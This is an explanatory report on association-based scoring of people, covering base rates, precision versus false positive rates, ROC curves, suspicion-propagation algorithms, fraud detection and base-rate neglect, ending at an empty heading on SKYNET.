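# Scoring people by their associations: base rates, thresholds and audits in large-population classifiers

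## How a classifier scores people, and the terms for its errors

Association scoring means rating a person partly from facts about other people, such as those the person calls, lives with, is related to or shops alongside. Lenders, police forces, intelligence agencies and child welfare offices have tried some form of it. ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009), for example, reported that American Express had cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, from $10,800 to $3,800. By his own account he had never paid late and rarely carried a balance. His credit score was 764 out of 850, which most lenders would call excellent. One reason given in the company's letter was that other customers of the places where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express".

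The company told the broadcaster that a customer's level of debt was the main factor in any cut, and it would not tell Johnson which shops had counted against him. Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, reported that two days after the broadcast the company admitted shopping patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some reductions and announced that it had stopped using them. It denied ever keeping a blacklist of merchants. Nobody outside the company can work out how much of Johnson's $7,000 cut came from other shoppers' behavior and how much from his own account, but the letter leaves little doubt that other shoppers' behavior was a factor.

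### Scores, thresholds and flags

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes. In this report there are usually two classes, people who have some property and people who do not. A person who truly has the property is a target. For American Express, a target was a customer who would fail to repay.

Most classifiers work in two steps. They first turn a set of facts about a person, called features, into a score, a number meant to be higher for people more likely to be targets. Then they flag anyone whose score is above a threshold. A flag is the decision that the score is high enough for action, such as a lower credit limit, a search at an airport or a visit from a caseworker. A lower threshold catches more targets but also flags more people who are not targets. Organisations choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake, by counting how many cases their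 staff can handle, or by working to a quota.

The input that hurt Johnson was an association feature, which describes other people connected to a person, in this case through the shops they had in common. A resemblance feature measures how closely a person's own behaviour matches that of known targets, and it requires no link to any of them. ABC News also reported an example of this kind. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the card issuer CompuCredit marked customers down for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling or to retread their tyres, apparently on the theory that people in financial trouble buy such things. CompuCredit settled for $114 million in credits to customers and admitted no wrongdoing. The difference between the two kinds of feature can be small. Johnson's visit to a shop was his own behaviour, and it became an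 association feature only when the company looked up how the shop's other customers had repaid their debts.

What counts as a target depends on the setting. Intelligence agencies have searched phone records for members of terrorist groups, and the officials who run watchlists and passenger screening look for travellers who mean to attack an aircraft. Some police departments have listed people likely to shoot someone or be shot. Lenders look for borrowers who will default, and child welfare agencies look for children who will come to serious harm at home. In several of these settings nobody can observe the property that matters, so developers train the classifier on a proxy label, a recorded event such as an arrest or a child's removal from the family, and treat it as the property itself.

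### The four outcomes

Suppose a lender runs a classifier over 10,000 cardholders, of whom 1,000 will default. (These figures are invented.) Each cardholder falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will default (target) | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Will repay (non-target) | 900 false positives | 8,100 true negatives | 9,000 |
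| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of the scored population who are targets: 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%.
- The true positive rate is the share of targets who get a flag: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate. Doctors call the true positive rate sensitivity, and computer scientists often call it recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets who get a flag: 900 out of 9,000, or 10%.
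- Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets: 800 out of 1,700, or about 47%.

The true and false positive rates each come from a single row of the table, while precision comes from a column and so mixes the two rows. A classifier can therefore have a false positive rate of 10% even though 53% of the people it flags would have repaid. For a customer who pays her bills, the false positive rate is the chance of being flagged. A manager who wants to know what share of the flagged people were flagged correctly needs precision. Confusing the two measures is among the most common errors people make about base rates.

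Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute for any of these measures. The lender's classifier is right about 8,900 of 10,000 people, or 89%, while a rule that flags nobody would be right about 9,000, or 90%. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* rejects accuracy for this reason when the rarer class is the one of interest.

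Precision can also be worked out without the table. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes it in terms of the two rates and *r*, the number of targets divided by the number of non-targets:

precision = true positive rate ÷ (true positive rate + false positive rate ÷ *r*)

With the lender's figures, *r* is 1/9, and the formula gives 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or 47% again. As targets become rarer, *r* shrinks, the last term grows and precision falls towards zero, unless the false positive rate is exactly zero.

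### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

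The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among targets than among non-targets. Doctors use it to interpret test results, and the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios* defines the ratio for a positive test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Like those rates, the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is.

Suppose someone wakes to a wet pavement and wonders whether it rained overnight. If it rains on one night in five, the odds of rain before they look outside are 1 to 4. The pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights, and after 15% of dry ones because the council washes the street. A wet pavement is therefore six times as common after rain, so seeing one multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. In a desert town where it rains on one night in fifty, the same sixfold increase would raise the odds from 1 to 49 to only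 6 to 49, a probability of about 11%.

For the lender, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. It raises the odds of default from 1:9 to 8:9, which is equivalent to the 47% precision in the table. The absence of a flag is also evidence. It is less common among defaulters (20%) than among those who repay (90%), so its ratio is below 1 and it lowers the probability of default from 10% to about 2.4%.

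The same calculation works for a single feature. If 30% of defaulters and 15% of reliable customers used a particular shop, a visit there would have a likelihood ratio of 2. It would double the odds of default, raising a customer's probability from 10% to about 18%. The visit would be evidence of default, but most of that shop's customers would still repay. A visit to the shop next door would not justify doubling the odds again, because people who go to one shop in a shopping centre tend to go to its neighbours. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both among targets and among non-targets.

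### The ROC curve, and why it leaves precision out

All the figures so far are for a single threshold. To judge a classifier across every threshold, researchers usually draw its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection. They start with the threshold so high that nobody is flagged, lower it step by step until everybody is, and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the result in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every target outranks every non-target.

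The AUC does not depend on the base rate. Each axis of the plot is a proportion within one group, so adding more non-targets of the same kind multiplies the false positives and the total number of non-targets by the same factor, which leaves the false positive rate unchanged. The AUC read as a probability is also independent of the base rate, because it compares one person drawn from each group, whatever the sizes of the groups.

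You therefore can't work out a classifier's precision from its AUC alone. If the lender uses the same classifier, with the same curve and threshold, on 10,000 people of whom only 100 will default, it flags 80 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900. Precision drops from 47% to about 7.5%, while the AUC stays the same.

A classifier with a high AUC can also put non-targets at the top of its list, which is the part that people act on. Suppose that 100 non-targets have the highest scores, the 100 targets come next, and the remaining 9,800 people score lower. Every target outranks 9,800 of the 9,900 non-targets, so the AUC is 0.99, but an investigator who works through the first 100 names will find no targets. The case is contrived, but a milder version could arise wherever some group of innocent people, such as journalists who phone militants for work, looks more suspicious on paper than the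 targets do.

Researchers disagree about whether ROC plots are suitable when one class is much rarer than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that they can mislead in such cases and recommend plotting precision against recall. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends ROC plots, in part because random scores always give the same baseline AUC of 0.5, whatever the mix of cases. Each position seems right for a different use. A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate is useful for comparing two ranking methods on data sets with different base rates. But anyone about to act against the people on a list has to take the base rate into account, so an AUC alone is close to useless for that purpose.

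A score can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong base rate. Williams shows that the odds a classifier assigns to a case are the likelihood ratio of the evidence multiplied by the ratio of targets to non-targets in the training data. Developers often train on equal numbers of each because real targets are scarce. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 then gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. In a population where one person in a hundred is a target, the correct probability is 7.5%. The error doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't be detected from the ROC curve.

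### Two meanings of "guilt by association"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats guilt by association as a version of the *ad hominem* fallacy, which attacks the speaker instead of the argument. Its example, from the McCarthy years, is the claim that Secretary of State Dean Acheson must be soft on communism because he invited so many liberals to his cocktail parties. Acheson was in fact strongly anti-communist and the architect of the policy of containing Soviet power. Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, a university writing guide, points out that the reasoning can be bad even when the association is real. Acheson may well have invited many liberals, but his guest list was not evidence about his policy.

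Computer scientists also use the term "guilt by association" for a family of algorithms that combine many weak signals from a person's associations into a stronger one. *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* (Koutra, Ke and colleagues, 2011) proves that three of the best-known methods solve nearly the same matrix problem. It opens with the example of a man called Smith, several of whose friends have committed petty thefts, and remarks that most people would not be surprised to find that Smith is a hardened criminal. His friends' thefts may well multiply the odds that he is one, but by Bayes' rule the probability also depends on how rare hardened criminals are, which the example leaves out.

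The phone company AT&T was an early commercial user of scoring by association. In *Communities of Interest*, Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001) took each new account a week after it went live, listed the numbers it was most in touch with, and checked which of those the company's security staff had already labelled as fraudulent. They then ranked the new accounts by how much fraud surrounded them. In 105 cases that went to the security staff, accounts with more fraudulent contacts were more likely to be fraudulent, though the trend was noisy. The FBI also asked several phone companies for "communities of interest" analysis of Americans' calls, according to government documents studied by *The New York Times* and described in *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Verizon replied that it had no such technology.

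The term is still in technical use. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) lists "guilt-by-association features" among the standard inputs to a fraud model. Many of the methods assume homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of ways to find fake profiles on social networks, identifies homophily as the usual assumption behind one large group of these methods. Unlike the fallacy, homophily is a claim about frequencies, which data can support or refute. Geneticists borrowed the phrase "guilt by association" for inferring what a gene does from the genes it interacts with, but Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, found that the useful information in gene networks was typically concentrated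 in very few interactions, and that nothing learned from those could be relied on for the rest of the network.

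## When an association is evidence, and how suspicion is passed along links

People who build classifiers use "association" to mean at least three things. A direct link is a recorded contact between two people, such as a phone call, a meeting or a payment. Shared membership means that two people share a household, employer, group chat or address, whether or not they have ever spoken. Resemblance means that a person is similar to known targets, even if they have no connection to them. Any of the three can be good evidence, but they tend to wrongly implicate different innocent people.

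### Lawyers, shopkeepers, siblings and journalists

Direct links are poor evidence about people whose job is to talk to suspects. A criminal defence lawyer phones accused people often and at length, so a system that weights links by the number of calls will rate her ties to them as strong. But nearly every defence lawyer makes such calls. If 95% of the few lawyers who are criminals have called a known criminal, and 90% of the other lawyers have too, the likelihood ratio among lawyers is about 1.06, and the call is very weak evidence about any of them. The same call from a retired dentist might be strong evidence. The likelihood ratio depends on the comparison group, and a classifier that has no data on occupations will apply the ratio for the whole population to the lawyer.

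If 40% of a town's targets call the same takeaway, and so do 40% of everybody else, a call to it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Yet the owner will have more known targets among his callers than almost anyone in town, because he has more callers, and any two strangers who order from him will be two steps apart in the phone records. Cortes and colleagues at AT&T had this problem when they tried to match a disconnected fraudster to a new account by comparing whom the old and new accounts called. Many accounts have telemarketers or advertised customer service numbers in common, so the researchers wanted a measure that gave more weight to shared contacts whom few other people call. For most purposes, they also kept only an account's nine strongest links in each direction. They noted that keeping more links can do harm if a few per cent of all calls are wrong numbers.

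Homophily doesn't justify inferring shared membership between siblings, because it concerns whom people choose to associate with, and people don't choose their siblings. A man whose brother belongs to an armed group will have lived at the same addresses and may phone him every week, whatever he thinks of the group. The tie could still be evidence if such groups recruit within families, but someone would have to measure how often they do.

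The size and rarity of the shared group matter too. Friedland and Jensen (2007) searched millions of employment records from the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then oversaw American stockbrokers, for small groups of people who had shared an unusual sequence of employers. Members of these groups were at higher risk of fraud than people in random groups or in other groups that had shared employers. This makes sense because two brokers who moved through the same three small firms in the same order probably know each other, whereas two who both worked at the country's largest firm may never have met.

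A classifier can flag a journalist who covers an insurgency both for her direct links to its members and for her resemblance to them. She phones them and travels where they travel, perhaps with a second phone. Deleting all her calls with militants would not clear her if the classifier compares patterns of behaviour, as SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program, did with phone records. Fraud researchers have a similar difficulty. Experts at INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, use the term "black holes" for phone users who never return a call. Some fraudsters have one-sided calling patterns like this, but so would an emergency room or a help desk.

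### How much one link is worth

A link is evidence that someone is a target only if its likelihood ratio is above 1. Suppose that 30% of targets have called a known target, against 0.3% of everyone else. The ratio is 100, which is very strong for a single feature. In a country of 10 million people with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, there are 1,000 targets and 9,999,000 non-targets. The callers include 300 of the targets and 29,997 of the non-targets. The call raises the odds that a person is a target from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999. A caller is therefore about a hundred times as likely to be a target as an average member of the public, but only about 1% of callers (300 ÷ 30,297) are targets.

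A second call, to a different known target, would bring the probability to about 50% if it were independent of the first and had the same ratio. It usually won't be independent, because known targets tend to know each other. A mechanic who repairs one man's car may well get a call from that man's cousin. Suppose that 40% of the 300 guilty callers and 20% of the innocent ones have also called a second known target. The second call then has a ratio of 2 instead of 100, and the probability goes from 1% to about 2%. An analyst who used the ratio of 100 twice would get about 50%, which is about 25 times too high.

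### Macskassy and Provost's suspicion scores

The example assumes that somebody already knows which people are targets. In a large network that is true of very few people, so most of the population has no contact with anyone whose status is known, and counting suspicious contacts gives them all a zero. In 2005 Sofus Macskassy and Foster Provost, computer scientists at New York University, published an algorithm that deals with this by passing scores from person to person. They had intelligence analysts in mind as its users. It works as follows:

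1. Fix the score of every seed, meaning every person already labelled as malicious, at 1. (Anyone known to be innocent would get a fixed score of 0.) Everybody else starts at 0.01.
2. Replace each remaining person's score with the average score of their associates, weighted by how many times the two are known to have interacted.
3. Do this for everyone at once, and repeat it for 100 rounds. Plain repetition can make the scores flip back and forth between two sets of values, so each round moves people only part of the way to their new average, and the step shrinks by 1% every time.
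4. Get more data on the 50 highest scorers whom nobody has yet looked up, add any new contacts to the network and score everyone again. Stop when there is nobody left to look up, or at the 25th pass.

The algorithm looks up all the seeds before the first of these batches of 50. In real life, looking someone up could mean a subpoena, surveillance or a phone tap, so the authors limited lookups to the people with the highest scores.

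An example with six invented people shows the averaging. Ana is a known target, and the police have cleared Farah. Ben has spoken to Ana three times and to Cleo once. Cleo has also spoken once to Dan, who has spoken three times to Farah. Sol keeps a shop, and each of the other five has phoned him once. In the first round, Ben's score becomes (3 × 1 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 5, or about 0.60. Cleo's three contacts all still have 0.01, so her score stays at 0.01. In the second round, her score becomes the average of Ben's 0.604, Dan's 0.004 and Sol's 0.206, which is 0.27. The table leaves out the shrinking step, which makes the scores change more slowly but does not alter their final values in this example.

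| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Cleo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Dan | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sol | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Cleo ends up with a score of 0.50, although she has never had any contact with Ana. That can't be read as a 50% probability, because the calculation doesn't use the base rate. Her score would be the same in a country with a thousand targets or a million. The starting values don't affect the final score either. If an analyst had other evidence against Cleo and started her at 0.90, she would still settle at 0.50.

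The example depends heavily on Farah having been cleared. Otherwise, Ana's 1 would be the only fixed score in the network, and repeated averaging would raise the other five scores to 1 as well. Macskassy and Provost's test data included nobody identified as innocent, so the ranking among people linked to a seed by some chain of contacts must have come from how quickly suspicion reached each of them before the rounds of averaging ended.

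### Eleven simulated populations

The eleven test data sets came from a simulator built for a US Department of Defense program, and each contained between 986 and 16,743 people. In most of them, some of the seeds were innocent people mislabelled as malicious. The table shows how many of the 100 highest scorers were truly malicious, before any extra data gathering and after all of it. Each arrow is one data set. The last column shows how many malicious people a random list of 100 would contain on average, calculated from the make-up of each population.

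| Seeds wrongly labelled | Malicious people in the top 100, first → last ranking | In a random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 → 100, 86 → 100, 100 → 100 | 16 to 29 |
| 6% to 27% | 21 → 99, 55 → 84, 56 → 34, 93 → 84 | 11 to 48 |
| 65% to 77% | 21 → 4, 22 → 18, 23 → 5, 32 → 1 | 27 to 31 |

The algorithm did extremely well with correct seeds. When up to about a quarter of the seeds were wrong, its results were mixed but better than chance. Macskassy and Provost attribute this robustness to how malicious people behaved in the simulation: they communicated as much as anyone else but with far fewer people, so their ties to each other were unusually strong. That pattern is a property of the simulator, and a real group that forbade its members to phone each other would give the algorithm much less evidence.

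When most of the seeds were wrong, the rankings were worse than chance, and more data made them worse still. An innocent person wrongly labelled as malicious has mostly innocent friends, whose scores rise first, while the real targets mostly talk to one another and sink to the bottom. According to the paper, the system would have done well in three of the four cases if someone had reversed the ranking. The equivalent mistake among the six people above would be to mix up Ana and Farah. If Farah is the real target, Dan, who talks to her most, has the lowest score of anyone not yet labelled. An analyst couldn't know to reverse the list without first finding out that the seeds were wrong, and in the meantime the algorithm would be choosing the next 50 people to investigate from among the friends of innocent people.

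Macskassy and Provost also tried using a profile of each person's own characteristics as the starting score. Even a profile that separated malicious people from innocent ones almost perfectly helped in only three of the eleven data sets. The labels spreading from the seeds overrode it, just as they would override Cleo's 0.90. This seems to me the most worrying result for a system meant to judge individuals, because the labels of people several steps away can cancel strong evidence about a person.

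The counts do not carry over to real populations, because between 11% and 48% of the simulated people were malicious. In the data set with the highest share, 84 of the final top 100 were malicious, but being on that list multiplied the odds of being malicious by only about 6. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that ratio gives a probability of roughly 0.06%. The best result, 99 out of 100 in a data set where 11% were malicious, corresponds to a ratio of about 780 and a probability of 7% at that base rate, but the estimate depends on a single innocent person in the top 100. Macskassy and Provost warned that the counts reflect the share of malicious people in each data set, and offered this as one reason why two data sets with similar AUCs finished with 99 and 34 malicious people in the top 100. The share can't explain that difference, because it was larger in the data set that finished with 34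 (28% against 11%). David Jensen and colleagues used a separate simulation to study whether following links can make up for a low base rate.

### Three algorithms with nearly the same equation

Averaging is one way to pass suspicion along links. Koutra and colleagues proved that three other methods involve solving nearly the same matrix problem. *Data Mining Meets HCI*, the doctoral thesis of their co-author Chau (2012), shows the three methods' equations side by side.

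In a random walk with restarts, a walker starts at a seed, follows links at random, and occasionally jumps back to a seed. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends on them. Semi-supervised learning finds scores that stay close to the known labels while differing as little as possible between linked people. In belief propagation, a method from Bayesian statistics, the program sends a message along every link about how likely the person at the far end is to be a target, given what it has worked out about the person at the near end. It repeats this until the messages stop changing.

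| Method | Equation to solve for the scores *x* |
|---|---|
| Random walk with restarts | (I − *c*AD⁻¹) *x* = (1 − *c*) *y* |
| Semi-supervised learning | (I + *α*(D − A)) *x* = *y* |
| Belief propagation (approximate) | (I + *a*D − *c′*A) *x* = *y* |

Here *y* holds the labels known at the start, A records who is linked to whom, D holds each person's number of links, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The remaining letters are numbers that set how strongly one person's label affects the next person's. For belief propagation, *x* and *y* measure how far a probability is above or below one half, and the equation holds approximately when each link is weak evidence.

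Each equation says that the identity matrix minus some matrix W built from the links, multiplied by the scores, gives the known labels, up to a constant. The solution can be written as a sum:

*x* = *y* + W*y* + W²*y* + W³*y* + …

The first term of the sum is the labels themselves, the second is the labels passed along one link, the third is the labels passed along two, and so on. The sum converges only if W is small enough. For belief propagation, one condition that guarantees convergence depends on the largest number of contacts any person has. If that person is a shopkeeper with 999 contacts, then to meet the condition the program would have to treat a target's contact as less than 50.05% likely to be a target, where 50% means no information. Chau gives a second condition that is less strict when people differ widely in how many contacts they have.

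If everyone has the same number of links, the random walk and semi-supervised learning can be tuned to give identical scores, and on a random test network they rank people in the same order. Macskassy and Provost's averaging belongs to the same family, since its settled scores satisfy (D − A)*x* = 0 for everyone whose score is not fixed. So switching between these algorithms is unlikely to help a system with bad seeds or uninformative links.

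The choice does matter where homophily fails. Chau describes eBay fraudsters who built their reputations through bogus sales to accomplices. The accomplices also traded with honest customers. The suspicious pattern was a dense set of links between two kinds of account. Belief propagation can handle networks in which unlike people associate, but the other two methods, in the forms compared here, assume that linked people are alike.

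### Link-based fraud detection in practice

Fraud investigators have readily adopted these methods. Baesens (2015) calls fraud "a social phenomenon" and recommends adding network features to the usual data about each case. Véronique Van Vlasselaer and colleagues did this in *GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* (2016) to find companies that go bankrupt on purpose to avoid paying what they owe to the social security system. They linked companies through shared resources, a form of shared membership, and weighted the network by time. An algorithm then spread suspicion from known frauds, and a classifier used the results alongside each company's own characteristics. This avoids the washing-out that Macskassy and Provost found, because the company's own record stays a separate input and the classifier can learn how much weight to give it.

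Base rates are also higher here than in counter-terrorism. Belgian inspectors have used a national tool called MiningWatch since 2015 to rank companies by their risk of social security fraud. European Platform Undeclared Work's *MiningWatch* (2023), which does not mention links between companies, reports that inspections of construction employers marked as higher risk for one type of fraud found fraud in 50% of cases on average. Early forecasts were for a rise from 16% to 45%. Going from 16% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of only about 5, which would be useless for finding one person in 10,000.

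Alipay, the Chinese payments company, uses links on a far larger scale. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system there that automatically builds features from the transaction network and selects the useful ones, starting from millions of points in the network every day. Its designers preferred explicit features to the output of a graph neural network partly because risk analysts find that output hard to check.

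A graph neural network also combines information from a person's neighbours, but it learns from examples what information to pass along each kind of link and how to combine it. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes a common procedure for detecting fraud that filters out unhelpful neighbours, then scores each account, and corrects for the rarity of fraud during training.

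Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained such a network on Indian bank records to find money mules, customers whose accounts receive criminal funds and pass them on. A few of these customers never learn what their accounts were used for. The model connected accounts through shared addresses, postcodes and payment counterparties. An address had 1.4 accounts on average and a postcode 17, so a shared address was a much narrower link than a shared postcode. The model learned what the surroundings of a mule's account tend to look like, but unlike the algorithms above, it did not receive the labels of an account's neighbours as an input. Its method therefore falls somewhere between association and resemblance.

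The researchers tested it on 14,110 accounts, of which 373 belonged to confirmed mules, a base rate of 2.6%. It caught 337 of them and wrongly flagged 68 other accounts, for a precision of 83%. Its likelihood ratio was excellent, since a mule's account was about 180 times as likely to be flagged as any other account. If only one account in 1,000 belonged to a mule, the same error rates would give a precision of 15%, and at one in 10,000 it would be under 2%.

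It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the links. Ahmad and Deodhar compared the network with decision-tree models that had a summary of each account's own history but nothing about its neighbours. The best of these caught 222 mules at their chosen thresholds, 115 fewer than the network. But summarising the history also removed the order of events, and letting the network sample more neighbours improved its results by about as much as the whole gap between it and the trees. For the first 100 alerts, the trees were as good as the network or better. One of them found 99 mules, against the network's 92. By 500 alerts the network was well ahead, with a precision of 68% against 56%. A small team that can check only 100 accounts might do better without the links.

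Links can also determine who gets reviewed. In *DOiT* (2026), a study of anti-money-laundering reviews, one model picks a fixed number of accounts, the system adds up to five stored neighbours for each, and a graph neural network then ranks the enlarged group. An account can therefore come up for review solely because a neighbour did. According to the study's full title, better ranking of money flows "can coexist with worse account selection".

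Wrong labels remain a problem even for a model that never sees the labels of an account's neighbours. Ahmad and Deodhar treated every account without a confirmed finding against it as innocent. If investigators missed a ring of mules, the model learned from those accounts that the ring's pattern was normal. The test could not reveal the mistake because its labels came from the same investigations.

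## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

If money mules were as rare as one account in 10,000, the precision of Ahmad and Deodhar's detector would fall from 83% to under 2%, even with the same error rates. Results like this surprise people because of base-rate neglect, the habit of judging how likely someone is to be a target from evidence about that person while giving little or no weight to how common targets are. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, describes it as ignoring base rates in favour of details about the case, when people should combine the two.

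### Base-rate neglect and two similar mistakes

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

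Someone who answers 99% could have got there in several ways. They may know that the disease is rare but ignore that fact, which is base-rate neglect. They may have confused the false positive rate, which is the share of healthy people who test positive (1%), with the share of positive results that belong to healthy people (actually 99%). Lawyers call a version of this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Or they may have heard that the test is "99% accurate" and assumed that 99% of its positive results are right, which confuses accuracy with precision.

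These mistakes need different corrections. A reminder that the disease is rare may be enough for someone who overlooked it. It won't help an official who thinks a false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of flagged people are innocent, because he believes he already has the answer and doesn't need the base rate.

### Experiments with lawyers and taxis

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each one was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other that the set had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high for the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.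 Even when a sketch gave no clue to the profession, people put the probability that it described an engineer at about 50%, though it should have been 70% for the first group and 30% for the second.

Bar-Hillel's paper made another problem famous. One taxi company owns 85% of the cabs in a city and another owns the other 15%. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it belonged to the smaller company. In tests, the witness correctly identifies each company's cabs 80% of the time. The probability that the witness is right is 41%, but people tend to say about 80%, according to Hofstra University's lecture slide *Base-Rate Fallacy*. The witness's statement has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 20%, or 4, which raises the odds that the cab came from the smaller company from 15:85 to 60:85, or about 41%.

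Bar-Hillel explains the error by arguing that people rank pieces of information by relevance and rely on whichever seems most relevant. The witness saw this particular cab, while the companies' market shares seem to have nothing to do with the accident. When both pieces of information seemed equally relevant, people did combine them. If she is right, base-rate neglect should be common in surveillance, because a score describes one man's phone and so seems more relevant than a base rate, which describes a whole population.

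People don't always neglect base rates. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) repeated the experiment with engineers and lawyers but let people draw the sketches at random themselves, and their judgments came closer to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that many such errors shrink when a problem is about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Later experiments supported this for natural frequencies, which are counts of cases with the base rate built in. For example, the taxi problem can be stated as 100 accidents, 15 involving the smaller company's cabs and 85 the larger one's. The witness correctly names the smaller company in 12 of the 15 and wrongly names it in 17 of the 85, so 12 of the 29 accusations are right, which is the same 41%. Most people find the division much easier to see in this form, although many still get such problems wrong.

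### How low the false positive rate has to be

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a simple test of whether a classifier can be precise. A flagged person is more likely than not to be a target only if the odds after the flag are above 1, which requires

false positive rate < true positive rate × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

When targets are rare, 1 minus the base rate is almost 1, and the true positive rate can't be more than 1. So for most flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be below the base rate. If one person in 10,000 is a target, the classifier has to flag fewer than one in 10,000 innocent people. To reach 90% precision, it can flag no more than about one in 90,000.

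| False positive rate | Precision if it catches every target | Precision if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the base rate | 91% | 83% |
| Equal to the base rate | 50% | 33% |
| 10 times the base rate | 9% | 5% |
| 100 times the base rate | 1% | 0.5% |

Catching more targets does little to improve precision. A classifier that already finds half of them can at best double the number it catches, whereas its false alarm rate may have to fall a hundredfold. For this reason Axelsson called the false alarm rate the limiting factor in detecting break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector never missed an intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would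 be real, and he expected that everyone would ignore them.

DNA profiles show that a test can meet this standard. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, puts the chance that a standard profile matches an unrelated person at around one in a trillion or lower. A search of a million profiles would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a coincidental match, so a match is strong evidence even if only one person in the database is guilty. No behavioural score has a false positive rate close to one in a trillion. The DNA figure leaves out laboratory mistakes, which are far more common than coincidental matches.

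### Schneier's false-alarm argument

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the best-known case against searching for terrorists this way. In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent?* (2003), he imagines a police database that lists everyone as innocent or guilty, in a population where one person in 10,000 is guilty. If one entry in a million is wrong, the police arrest one innocent person for every 100 guilty ones. If one in a hundred is wrong, they arrest 100 innocent people for every guilty one. He acknowledges that the example uses the same error rate for false positives and false negatives and ignores dependencies in the data.

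*Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier, 2006) uses larger numbers. Americans generate about a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, or roughly ten per person per day. Suppose ten of those events are real plots and a system wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The police would get a billion false alarms for every real plot, or 27 million a day. With a false positive rate of one in a million, they would still get about 2,750 a day.

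The billion false alarms come partly from counting events instead of people. A 1% false positive rate per event would flag the average American every ten days, and no agency would run such a system. One commenter on the essay called the example "a bit rigged" for this reason. But the idea still fails if we count people. With 100 plotters among 300 million people, a 1% false positive rate would implicate 3 million innocent people, or 30,000 for each plotter.

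Schneier's argument also depends on what happens after a false alarm. He thought data mining succeeded against credit card fraud because about 1% of cards were stolen and misused each year, thieves' purchases followed recognisable patterns, and a false alarm led only to a phone call to the customer. He argued that data mining for terrorists had none of these advantages.

Another commenter pointed out that doctors test for rare diseases in two steps, with a cheap screening test first and a better test for people who test positive. In Axelsson's example, a second test with the same error rates would leave 98 sick people and 100 healthy ones flagged, raising precision from 1% to about 50%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. An analyst who checks a flagged phone by looking again at where it travelled will tend to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

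### SKYNET's two false alarm rates

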